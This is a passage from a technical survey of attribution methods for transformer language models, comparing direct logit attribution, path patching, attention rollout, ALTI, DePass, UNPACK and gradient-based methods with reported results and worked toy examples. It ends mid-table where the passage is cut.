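Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, compare a full direct accounting with interventions that trace the answer to its source. Their prompts list short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence at the end. They score each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other one. Margins are in nats, so a margin of 2 means that the model gives the right label about 7 times the probability of the other. For single-token labels, the margin is a logit difference.

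They added up the direct contributions of every head and MLP, dividing by the final scale from the same run. In Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, the total matched the model's own margin to within 0.045 nats on average. They then flipped the class, so that the other label became correct, and measured how each contribution changed.

| Component | Contribution to margin | Change when the class flips |
|---|---|---|
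| Attention, layers 21–29 | +0.14 | −0.36 |
| Attention, layers 30–35 | +0.66 | −1.12 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 | +0.25 |
| Whole model | +0.68 | −1.33 |

By this accounting, attention in the last six layers produces nearly all of the answer, though these layers largely pass on information that other heads collected. Gao and Gao identified "reader" heads, mostly in earlier layers, that attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of similar sentences and copy those labels. To test them, they replaced the outputs of twenty reader heads in the original run with those from a twin prompt that differed in the class of one sentence. On prompts with rare-word labels, this changed the margin by −1.08 nats, or 60% of the −1.80 difference between the two prompts.

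They then repeated the swap while holding parts of the late layers at their original inputs. Holding the late attention heads shrank the effect to −0.81, and also holding the late MLPs shrank it to −0.39. So a little over a third of the readers' effect went straight to the logits. The rest passed through later components, and the direct accounting attributes it to them.

Two heads in layers 22 and 23 that encode the class of the new sentence are an even clearer case. Swapping their outputs moved the margin by −0.53 nats, 40% of the effect of flipping the new sentence's class. When the researchers held the queries of the later attention heads and the inputs of the late MLPs fixed, only −0.01 nats remained. Direct logit attribution would attribute almost none of the flip's effect to these heads, because nearly all of their influence comes from changing where later heads attend.

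As Gao and Gao describe it, direct accounting credits each nat to the last component that wrote it, while tracing credits it to its source. How much the two differ depends on the model. In SmolLM3-3B, about 37% of the readers' effect was direct, much as in Qwen. In Llama-3.2-3B, holding the late layers fixed didn't reduce the effect at all, so the readers there seem to write directly to the logits.

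A large direct score didn't reliably predict the effect of removal either. The researchers expected that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but it fell by 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. These results come from a narrow task with two classes and short sentences, though direct scores can be computed the same way on any prompt.

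### When later heads erase an earlier vector

The readers' direct scores understated their importance. Erasure can instead make an early component look more important than it is. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example in gelu-4l, a small model with four layers numbered 0 to 3.

They tracked how much of each component's output was still in the stream at later points. Their measure was the projection ratio,

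$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2},$$

with the stream as $a$ and the component's output as $b$. It is 1 when the stream contains all of $b$, 0 when it contains none, and negative when it contains the opposite.

The most striking case was head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2). Across 300 random samples of training text, its ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then dropped to about 0.12 during the attention step of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads (2 to 7) consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed about 91% of it (the median across positions and texts).

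This could have been a coincidence, since the six heads might write in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads copy, without changing the heads' attention weights. The heads then mostly stopped writing against L0H2, and the ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading L0H2's output.

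Direct logit attribution scores L0H2's vector as if it reached the end of the model intact, and credits the negative copy to the six heads. Janiak and colleagues measured both scores for the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 texts, counting only the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the six heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

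The sum over all components is still correct, because the two scores cancel in the total just as the two vectors cancel in the stream. But it would be a mistake to conclude from L0H2's score alone that the prediction would be much worse without it. Similarly, in the previous section's two-token example, layer 1 contributes 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1.

The researchers also built four prompts on which the score is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 has a clearly positive score for "bottom" over "top", but it seems to favour "bottom" whatever the text is about, rather than help work out the answer. Its score hardly changed when the researchers gave it input from unrelated texts, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads on these prompts changed a great deal, as expected.

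Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. I would put this less strongly, because it depends on the baseline. Direct logit attribution implicitly compares a head's output with zero, and by that measure L0H2 does add to the logit of "bottom". Compared with its output on other texts, L0H2's output here adds almost nothing to that logit. The second comparison is better for explaining why the model predicted "bottom" on this prompt.

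They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one token cancels out, and adding patching experiments that also measure indirect effects. The study covers one head in one small model and doesn't show how common such complete erasure is in larger models.

### Direct effects in the greater-than circuit

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* that unembedding readings worked well. They gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. When they multiplied the outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 by the unembedding, they found that both layers raise the logits of years after the start year.

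Hanna and colleagues worried about this method because it skipped the final normalization, so they checked it with path patching, which changes a component's output along one chosen path and leaves its other paths alone. They replaced the start year's last two digits with "01", recorded a component's new output, and substituted it only on the direct path to the logits, so later layers still received the original output. The resulting change in the logits, with the normalization recomputed, is the component's direct effect.

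For the most important neurons of MLP 10, the two methods gave nearly identical patterns and differed only in magnitude. Hanna and colleagues state that their readings of whole MLPs and attention heads could be reproduced in the same way. This is good evidence that, on this task, the treatment of normalization didn't distort the results for which years a component favours. Because the magnitudes differed, we can't assume the same for the exact size of a contribution.

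This agreement doesn't conflict with the erasure result, because both methods measure the direct effect. Neither would detect a later layer reading a component's output and cancelling it. In the gelu-4l model, path patching from L0H2 straight to the logits would also leave the six erasing heads unchanged. The components in the greater-than study were mostly in the second half of the network, so fewer later layers could erase their output.

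Hanna and colleagues also measured indirect effects by patching what each MLP sends to the later MLPs. The percentages show how far the model's performance dropped.

| Component | Direct path patched | Indirect paths patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only affect the output directly. For MLP 10, the unembedding reading captures most of its effect on the output. For MLP 8, the reading misses most of the effect and doesn't show the greater-than pattern that appears for MLPs 9 and 10.

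We could misjudge the circuit's attention heads more badly. Their outputs most strongly favour the start year itself, so for a war that began in 1732, their direct effect is to raise the logit of "32", which is a wrong answer. The heads still help, because they supply the year that the answer has to exceed to the MLPs at the end of the sentence, which have no access to earlier tokens on their own. If we judged the heads only by their direct effect, we would conclude that they do harm.

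## Decomposing the forward pass into contributions of the input embeddings

Direct logit attribution stops at a layer's output vector. Another group of methods goes further back by splitting every vector in the model into parts, one for each input token. The split is simple at first because the vector at each position comes entirely from the token there. Attention then mixes the parts, and the methods compute each new split from the previous one. They need only the values from one ordinary forward pass, without gradients or changes to the network.

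The methods differ in how much of each layer they include. The first used only attention weights. Later ones added the residual connection (which adds a sublayer's input to its output), then the normalization steps, then the MLP. Including these components changed the results for the same layers, sometimes drastically.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020. As Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, describe it, the method first averages the attention weights of all heads in layer $l$. This gives a matrix $\bar A_l$ whose entry in row $t$ and column $s$ is the weight that position $t$ places on position $s$. To allow for the residual connection, it mixes this matrix in equal parts with the identity. It then multiplies the results across layers, here numbered from 1:

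$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 \bar A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R_l = \hat A_l\,\hat A_{l-1} \cdots \hat A_1 .$$

Row $t$ of $R_l$ gives each input token's share in position $t$ after layer $l$.

For example, suppose a prompt has two tokens, A followed by B. In layer 1, B's position places a weight of 0.8 on A, which the mixing step halves to 0.4. In layer 2, it places a weight of 0.4 on A, which is halved to 0.2, and it keeps 0.8 of its previous content. A's share at B's position after both layers is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. The first term is the contribution added in layer 2, and the second is the part of layer 1's contribution that remains after layer 2.

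Rollout therefore sums over paths, but each path's value is a product of shares. These shares are never negative and don't refer to any output token, so they can't show whether an input token raised or lowered the logit of "baseball". Rollout also doesn't account for the length of the vectors that the heads copy, and its equal weighting of attention and the residual connection is an assumption.

The final matrix has no separate term for each layer. We could still use a layer's own matrix to measure how much it mixes positions, or replace that matrix with the identity and see how the shares change. In the example, replacing layer 1's matrix lowers A's share from 0.52 to 0.20. Both measures describe how much information the layer moves between positions, rather than its effect on a logit. The same is true of the other methods that multiply share matrices.

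### How much does an attention block mix?

An attention head can give a position a large weight and still copy almost nothing from it if the copied vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, therefore measured the vectors themselves. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. These models normalize the residual stream after each addition, whereas the decoder-only models described so far normalize only the copy that a sublayer reads.

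Let $x_t$ be the vector that enters the attention block at position $t$, and $f^h(x_s)$ the vector that head $h$ copies from position $s$ before applying its weight. The block's output is

$$y_t = \mathrm{LN}\Big(x_t + \sum_s \sum_h \alpha^h_{ts} f^h(x_s)\Big).$$

Freezing the scale of the LayerNorm splits this output exactly into a part from other positions, a part from the position itself, and a constant:

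$$y_t = \underbrace{\sum_{s \ne t} g_t\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{ts} f^h(x_s)\Big)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{g_t\Big(x_t + \sum_h \alpha^h_{tt} f^h(x_t)\Big)}_{\text{own}} + \beta .$$

Here $g_t$ subtracts a part's own mean, divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector, and multiplies by the learned constants. The bias $\beta$ is the same for every input, so the researchers leave it out. They define the context-mixing ratio as the length of the context part divided by the sum of the two lengths:

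$$r_t = \frac{\|\mathrm{context}_t\|}{\|\mathrm{context}_t\| + \|\mathrm{own}_t\|} .$$

They computed this ratio for every token and layer on 992 Wikipedia passages and compared it with versions that include less of the block. The averages were as follows.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the copied vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
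| Attention weights, with a half-and-half residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, residual and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The same attention blocks can appear to do almost nothing but mix information across tokens, or to mostly preserve their input, depending on what the analysis includes. Including the residual connection makes the largest difference, because the vector it carries is much longer than the one attention adds. Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight, so it cannot produce a mixing ratio above 50%, whatever the model does.

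Even a ratio of 19% per layer can produce heavy mixing across the whole model, because small shares compound with depth. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers replaced 18.8% of a position's content, only about 8% of the original content would have stayed at that position throughout ($0.812^{12}$). This calculation is rough, since the lengths of vectors aren't true shares.

The ratio also varies widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% for individual tokens and layers in BERT-base. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's middle and later layers mix relatively more context into the positions of hidden words. They also point out that most words in BERT's training text are visible and fit their context, so the model mainly has to reproduce them. At every position, a decoder-only model has to predict a word it can't see, so its layers may not have the same ratio.

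### Adding the second normalization

In each BERT layer, an MLP, a second residual connection and a second normalization follow the attention block. Modarressi and colleagues' method, GlobEnc, includes the second residual connection and normalization but leaves out the MLP's output, because the MLP's activation function can't easily be split into contributions from each input. The MLP still has a slight influence, because the scale of the second normalization depends on the full vector, including the MLP's output. GlobEnc then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does, but without rollout's fixed equal weighting of attention and the residual, since GlobEnc's matrices already include the residual.

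Modarressi and colleagues compared the resulting token rankings with those from a gradient method, on a version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With the residual connection but no normalization, the average rank correlation was 0.73. It fell to −0.21 when they included only the first normalization, and was 0.77 when they included both normalizations. They found the same pattern on two other tasks.

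The learned constants seem to explain this result. In each normalization, a few coordinates have extreme constants, and those in the second normalization tend to be opposite to those in the first. The researchers suspect that the two sets partly cancel, so a measure that stops between them includes a distortion that the rest of the layer removes. The gradient ranking isn't a ground truth, but a change this large shows that including more of a layer doesn't necessarily give a better measure.

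Including the first normalization lowered BERT-base's average mixing ratio only from 22.3% to 18.8%, but it can still change the ranking of the tokens. The ratio is averaged over all sources, so it doesn't show how much was attributed to each one.

### Splitting the output of an MLP

An MLP never moves information between positions, but it can change each input token's share of the vector at a position. Suppose attention has written information about both "Honus" and "Wagner" into one position. A neuron that responds mainly to the "Wagner" part will increase the share from "Wagner".

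Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, included this effect by splitting each neuron's output with integrated gradients, a method that averages a function's slope on the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline here is zero. Let a neuron with activation function $\phi$ receive $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the $n$ tokens, with a sum $z$ other than zero. Token $j$ then gets

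$$z_j \int_0^1 \phi'(\lambda z)\, d\lambda = \frac{z_j}{z}\,\phi(z),$$

where the last step uses $\phi(0) = 0$.

Each token's share of the neuron's output therefore equals its share of the neuron's input. This is the same as freezing the neuron's multiplier, $\phi(z)/z$, at its value from the original run. For the earlier ReLU neuron with inputs of 2 and −1, the contributions are 2 and −1, the first of the three splits considered. Despite the name, the calculation needs no gradient of the model, because the integral has this simple form for each neuron.

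To measure how much the MLP matters, the researchers tabulated token-to-token contributions before and after each step and took one minus the rank correlation between the two tables. A score of 0 means the step left the order of the contributions unchanged. Averaged across layers, the MLP scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalization scored 0.27 and 0.38. The MLP's effect was larger in some layers, including layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base, so leaving it out does more harm there.

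They also found that the residual connection and normalization around an MLP tend to weaken its effect on these contributions. The score just after the MLP can therefore overstate how much the whole layer changes these contributions. When used to measure a layer, the score shows how much the layer rearranges token contributions, but again not how it affects the prediction.

The two Kobayashi papers also treat one bias differently, the learned constant that each head adds to the vectors it copies. The 2021 paper includes this constant in each source token's contribution, whereas the 2023 paper puts it in a separate term that belongs to no token. Both sums are exact, but the 2021 sum gives a token some credit for a constant that would be the same for any other token.

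### Comparing parts by distance

A weakness of measuring parts by their length is that two long vectors pointing in opposite directions both count as large contributions, even if they sum to zero. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) proposed measuring how close each part is to the full output instead. The method is called ALTI, for "Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions".

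ALTI uses the same split of the attention block as the 2021 norm-based analysis. Let $T_t(x_s)$ be the part of the output $y_t$ that comes from position $s$. Its share is

$$c_{ts} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - T_t(x_s)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_t\|_1 - \|y_t - T_t(x_k)\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. A part gets no credit if it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is.

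Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. First, the outputs at different positions tend to point in similar directions, while their parts point in more varied ones, so the direction of a part contains information that its length does not. Second, a few coordinates take extremely large values in these models, and they dominate the Euclidean length because it squares them.

Suppose an output of (10, 0) is the sum of (10, 0) from token A, (4, 3) from token B and (−4, −3) from token C. The last column gives each part's signed projection onto the first coordinate.

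| Token | Share by length | Share by ALTI | Signed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 91% | 10 |
| B | 25% | 9% | 4 |
| C | 25% | 0% | −4 |

B and C cancel, so removing both would leave the output unchanged. Scoring by length gives them half of the credit. ALTI gives them much less, but it doesn't distinguish opposing parts from irrelevant ones, so it doesn't show that C opposed the others. The signed projection does show this, and its scores add up to the output's first coordinate, but it requires choosing a direction. To explain one prediction, we can use the unembedding vector of the predicted token.

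ALTI combines layers as rollout does, by multiplying their contribution matrices, $R_l = C_l C_{l-1} \cdots C_1$. Each row of the product still sums to 1. ALTI covers the attention block but not the MLP, and its final scores are for tokens rather than layers.

### ALTI-Logit combines the two families

A later method, ALTI-Logit, uses both a signed projection and the matrix product. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, start from the same sum as direct logit attribution. They then split each attention output by the position it came from. Leaving out biases and the final normalization, the logit of token $w$ at position $t$ is

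$$\mathrm{logit}_w = h_0[t] \cdot u_w + \sum_l m_l \cdot u_w + \sum_l \sum_j T^l_{tj}\cdot u_w ,$$

where $T^l_{tj}$ is the vector that layer $l$'s attention brings to position $t$ from position $j$.

By the time layer $l$ reads position $j$, the vector there is already a mixture of input tokens. Let $M_{l-1}$ be ALTI's product matrix for the layers below, so that its entry $(j, s)$ is input token $s$'s share of the vector at position $j$. The credit that token $s$ gets through layer $l$ is then

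$$\Delta^l_s = \sum_j \big(T^l_{tj}\cdot u_w\big)\,(M_{l-1})_{js} .$$

In the paper's example, the vectors at positions 2 and 3 add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A simpler variant, Logit, treats each position as if it still contained only its own token, so it would give "upon" the whole 10 from its own position and nothing from the other.

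To find what ALTI-Logit credits to the layer itself, we can add up its tokens. Each row of $M_{l-1}$ sums to 1, so the shares disappear:

$$\sum_s \Delta^l_s = \sum_j T^l_{tj} \cdot u_w = a_l \cdot u_w .$$

This is the direct logit attribution of the layer's attention output, apart from biases. The layer's MLP has a separate direct term, $m_l \cdot u_w$, which the method doesn't divide among the tokens. So ALTI-Logit uses whole paths to credit tokens, but it credits layers with what their own vectors contribute. An early layer that only supplies information to later ones influences the matrix $M$ but gets no logit credit.

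In the earlier example of layer 2 partly cancelling layer 1, layer 1 writes 2 from token A into B's position, where B's own embedding is 1, and layer 2 writes −1.5. If we treat layer 2 as an attention head that reads its own position, ALTI divides the −1.5 into −1 for A and −0.5 for B, just as the exact path sum does. But the layers' scores are still 2 and −1.5, as in direct logit attribution, whereas the paths through layer 1 add up to only 1.

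The split generally won't match the path sum, because the shares in $M$ are never negative. Suppose a head's vector from one position adds 10 to the logit, with one token's information accounting for +14 and another's for −4. ALTI-Logit can only divide the 10 into two non-negative amounts, so it cannot show that the second token lowered the logit through that head. The token scores also leave out the MLP terms, which can be a large part of the logit.

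Still, tracking the mixture seems to help when the relevant word is far from the prediction. In tests on several models, Ferrando and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit picked out the subject that decides a verb's form more reliably than the simpler Logit variant.

### From a late attention head back to "France"

*Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) replaces ALTI's shares with the vectors themselves. The method freezes the attention weights, normalization factors and neurons' multipliers, then follows signed logit contributions backward one step at a time. Nguyễn applied it to gemma-2b, an 18-layer model, with the prompt "The capital city of France is".

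The first step is ordinary direct logit attribution. When Nguyễn compared "Paris" with other capital cities, the attention output of layer 15 stood out because it favoured "Paris" much more than the others. Splitting that output by head and source position showed that head 6 was reading from the position of "France".

A direct reading with a split by source token would end there. But the vector at "France" is itself a sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers added to it. If $v$ is one of these earlier vectors, its contribution to the logit through the head is

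$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_{\mathrm{France}}}\,(g \odot v)\, W_V W_O \cdot \tilde u_{\mathrm{Paris}} ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the head's attention weight on "France", and $g$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{France}}$ are the learned constants and the frozen scale of the normalization before the head. Nguyễn calculated this for every earlier vector at that position. The embedding of "France" contributed the most, more than the output of any attention or MLP sublayer in layers 1 to 14.

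So the credit for "Paris" moves from layer 15 to a vector that existed before any layer had run. Layer 15 still plays a part, because the path runs from the embedding through its head 6 to the output, and the head converts a vector for a country into one that favours its capital. Whole-pathway attribution would therefore still count the path towards layer 15. The decomposition also shows that the layers between the embedding and layer 15 contributed little content along this path, which a direct reading of layer 15 couldn't have shown.

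Nguyễn then applied the same projection to the embeddings of other countries and found that it mapped them to their own capitals, so the result for "France" is less likely to be a coincidence. This suggests that the embeddings already contain information about the capitals and that head 6 can extract it with one linear operation.

The earlier layers may still have been necessary. Because the method freezes the attention weight $\alpha$, it gives no credit to the components that made head 6 attend to "France" rather than to "city". It also covers only one step along one chosen route. It scores an earlier layer's contribution through head 6, and adding up the scores for all of that layer's later routes would give its total. Nguyễn avoids doing this because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

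Contributions also cancel in the first step of the analysis. Gemma-2b uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so an input token's embedding strongly favours that token as the next output. The first attention sublayer made a contribution of about the same size in the opposite direction. Nguyễn suggests that it was balancing out this built-in preference for repetition. If so, the sublayer's large negative score is little evidence of how the model found the capital.

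### Splitting every vector in one pass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits the residual streams at all positions into parts and carries them forward together, rather than following one route at a time. The token-wise version has one part for each input token. Each normalization multiplies every part by the same frozen factor, and each head applies its frozen attention weights and matrices to every part separately. Projecting the final parts onto the unembedding vector gives each input token a signed score, and these scores add up to the logit.

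For an MLP, the method has to divide each neuron's output among the parts. It first calculates how strongly each part $x_m$ matches the neuron's input weights $w_k$. It then converts these numbers into positive shares with a softmax:

$$\mathrm{share}_{mk} = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot x_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(w_k \cdot x_{m'})} .$$

The shares sum to 1, so they account for all of the MLP's output, unlike in ALTI-Logit. But this rule gives a fourth answer for the ReLU neuron that receives 2 and −1. The rule splits the output of 1 into 0.95 and 0.05, so the −1 receives positive credit even though it reduced the output.

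The formula gives a share to a part that contributes nothing, because $\exp(0) = 1$. If we add a third part equal to zero to the same neuron, that part gets 11% of the output. The shares still add up exactly to the output, as they did for the other three splits. Hong and colleagues compare the softmax with other rules in an appendix.

In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about an artist who lives in Berlin with "Germany". The highest scores go to "capital" (5.27) and "Berlin" (3.48). These scores combine every layer's effect on each token's information, so we can't tell from them which layer connected Berlin to Germany.

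We can recover a layer score by starting the decomposition at a chosen layer instead of at the input embeddings. The component-wise version splits the residual stream there into one part for each attention head or MLP neuron and another for the rest of the stream, then carries these parts through the remaining layers. The sum of the final scores of the layer's own parts includes both its direct contribution and its indirect contribution through later layers.

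In the toy model from the introduction, layer A adds 3 to an embedding of 1, and layer B then adds twice their sum, which is 8. If we freeze the multiplier, this procedure gives A its own 3 plus 6 of B's 8, for a total of 9, the same as the paths through A. If B is instead an MLP neuron and we split its output using the softmax rule, A gets 88% of that output, and the change of rule raises A's total to about 10.

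These scores overlap, as other path totals do, and each layer needs its own starting split. Because the method freezes attention, a layer's score still excludes its influence on where later heads attend.

### Giving credit for the choice of what to read

UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, passes credit backward from the logit. Chen and colleagues designed it to include components that influence later attention, as the two heads in Qwen3-4B do.

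They compare it with information flow routes, an earlier method by Ferrando and Voita that also passes scores backward and gives one to each token and component. As they describe it, that method traces only the content that heads copy, and its scores have no sign. If we added up its component scores by layer, a layer that suppressed the prediction would look like one that supported it.

UNPACK begins with direct logit attribution, using centred logits and a frozen final normalization. Each component's score then becomes an amount of credit to pass on to the components that supplied its input. For an attention head, the method first divides the credit among the positions from which the head read. It then divides each position's credit among three branches:

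- The value branch follows the content that the head copied.
- The key branch follows the components that made the source position attract attention.
- The query branch follows the components that determined what the head was looking for.

For an MLP, credit goes first to the active neurons and then to the components that activated them. The process repeats until all remaining credit reaches the input embeddings.

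In the earlier example of a head that copies a vector from "Wagner", freezing the attention weight gave all the credit to the source of that vector. The three-branch version of UNPACK gives that source only a third, and gives a third each to the components behind the key and the query. Chen and colleagues chose this equal division, and nothing in the model determines it.

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that some heads in this model detect the repeated name and others use this signal to change the queries of the late heads that copy the answer. Starting from those late heads, UNPACK ranked the heads that change their queries at the top of the query branch. A method that froze attention would have missed this connection.

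The choice of branches also changed the token scores. With only the key branch, "Alice" and its equivalents got the most credit on 21% of the prompts under the best settings. With all three branches and the same settings otherwise, they did so on 97%. This suggests that the extra branches capture something real on this task, though the task has a known mechanism and a short, regular prompt.

Signed credit creates a different problem when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two components contribute 5 and −4 to a quantity, for a total of 1. Dividing one unit of credit in proportion would give them 5 and −4, and repeating this over many layers could produce enormous scores. UNPACK prevents this by making the divisor at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here the divisor becomes 7.2 instead of 1, and the components get 0.69 and −0.56.

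Those amounts add up to only 0.14, so most of the unit is lost. UNPACK's token scores therefore don't generally add up to the logit, and Chen and colleagues report them as percentages of the total positive credit. The method also drops all biases, which removes another part of the original sum.

The limit on the divisor can affect the conclusions. On ten prompts, the researchers compared how much credit the first and second mentions of the repeated name got for predicting that name. With no limit, the first mention got 37 percentage points less than the second. With the limit at 0.8, it got 10 points more. The first mention got more credit at every non-zero setting they tried, but the size of the difference depended on the setting.

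UNPACK can score a layer if we add up the credit on all paths through it. Chen and colleagues warn that sums of absolute values can be misleading, because early attention heads and MLPs can get large scores just by lying on many paths. Looking at one branch at a time removed much of this effect in their experiments, but they had to know in advance which branch mattered.

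## Gradient and relevance methods that carry credit back to the input

Another way to trace credit backward is to use derivatives. A derivative measures how much the logit would change per unit change in some number inside the model. Neural network training software computes these derivatives in a backward pass from the logit to the embeddings. The derivatives for all coordinates of a vector form its gradient.

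### Derivatives at the input and at a layer

As we saw with residual networks, the derivative at the input is a sum over all paths. With $D_i$ for the derivative of block $i$ and $u$ for the column that turns the final stream into the logit, it is

$$(I + D_1)(I + D_2)\cdots(I + D_n)\,u .$$

The derivative with respect to block $i$'s own output vector has only the later brackets:

$$(I + D_{i+1})\cdots(I + D_n)\,u .$$

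This covers the paths from that vector onward, but not how the model produced the vector.

A derivative is a rate of change, so we have to multiply it by something to get a contribution. Gradient times input, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, define it, multiplies each token's embedding $x_t$ by its own gradient:

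$$R_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}}{\partial x_t} .$$

We can score a layer in the same way, by multiplying its output vector by the gradient at that vector. In a linear network, this gives the total of all paths through the layer, because the vector combines everything that led to it. In the earlier linear example, layer 1 wrote 2 and layer 2 cancelled half of it, so the derivative at layer 1's vector is 0.5. Layer 1's score is 1, the same as its path total.

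If we block the backward pass at every later layer, only $u$ remains, and the same multiplication gives direct logit attribution. So one formula gives either a per-vector score or a whole-pathway score, depending on whether the derivative passes through later layers.

### Tracing BERT's hidden vectors to the input

We can also take the derivative of a vector inside the model instead of the logit. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, introduced hidden token attribution to trace BERT's hidden vectors back to the input tokens. If $e_j^l$ is the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share that comes from input token $i$ is

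$$c^l_{ij} = \frac{\|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial e_j^l / \partial x_k\|} .$$

They applied this to 408 text examples averaging 58 tokens. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first of BERT's 12 layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The position's own token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers.

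These shares suggest much heavier mixing than the 19% average per attention block in the previous section's norm-based analysis. Part of the difference is probably that Brunner and colleagues add up a separate length for each token, while the norm-based method measures the length of the combined context vector, in which contributions from different tokens can cancel. With separate lengths, small effects add up: if each of the 57 other tokens had only 4% of the own token's effect, the own token's share would be just 30%. The derivative also includes the effects of the MLP and of any changes in the attention weights, which the norm-based method leaves out.

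Information about a token can remain even when the token's share is small. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden vectors to embeddings and used it to identify the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time.

Hidden token attribution measures how much mixing has occurred up to a given layer. Its formula includes no logits, so it doesn't score the layer's effect on a prediction.

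### Three answers for one nonlinear example

In the earlier two-token prompt, with A and B both equal to 1, layer 1 writes 2A at B's position, so the stream there becomes $s = B + 2A = 3$. Layer 2 now removes whatever exceeds 2 by writing $-\max(0, s - 2)$, which is −1 here, so the output is 2.

| Method | Token A | Token B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting one token to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 |
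| Integrated gradients from zero | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

Gradient times input gives both tokens zero because a small change to either one has no effect on the output. If we raise either token slightly, layer 2 subtracts the entire increase. The zeros are correct for small changes, but they don't explain where the output of 2 came from.

Setting A to zero lowers the stream to 1, which is below layer 2's threshold, so the output falls to 1. Setting B to zero lowers the stream to 2, and the output stays at 2. B gets no credit because A alone reaches the limit. The two scores don't add up to the output, since each comes from a separate experiment in which the other token is still present.

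We have already seen integrated gradients split a single neuron's output. Applied to the whole model, it averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For input coordinate $i$ and output $f$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \lambda(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\lambda .$$

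Here both tokens grow together from 0 to 1, so the stream equals $3\lambda$. Until $\lambda$ reaches 2/3, the output rises by 2 for each unit of A and by 1 for each unit of B. After that it stays flat. A's score is therefore 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, and B's is 1 × 2/3 = 2/3.

The scores from integrated gradients always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In this example the output at the baseline, $f(x')$, is 0, so the scores add up to the output, $f(x)$.

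Layer 1's score also changes with the method, because everything A contributes passes through layer 1. The layer's own output vector contributes 2 to the output. Multiplying that vector by its gradient gives 0, and removing the layer lowers the output by 1.

### The baseline and the integration path

Integrated gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the scores. If the baseline is A = 0 and B = 1, B stays constant and gets a score of 0. The output rises from 1 to 2, so A gets a score of 1, which equals the drop in output from setting A to zero.

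*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a zero embedding as the baseline for text. We can also average the scores over several baselines, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that they then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. Averaging over the two baselines just used gives A 7/6 and B 1/3, for a total of 1.5. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because it requires choices such as the baseline, and users usually have no correct answer to check them against.

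The route between baseline and input also matters. Instead of raising both tokens together, we could raise one first and then the other.

| Route from zero | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 0 |
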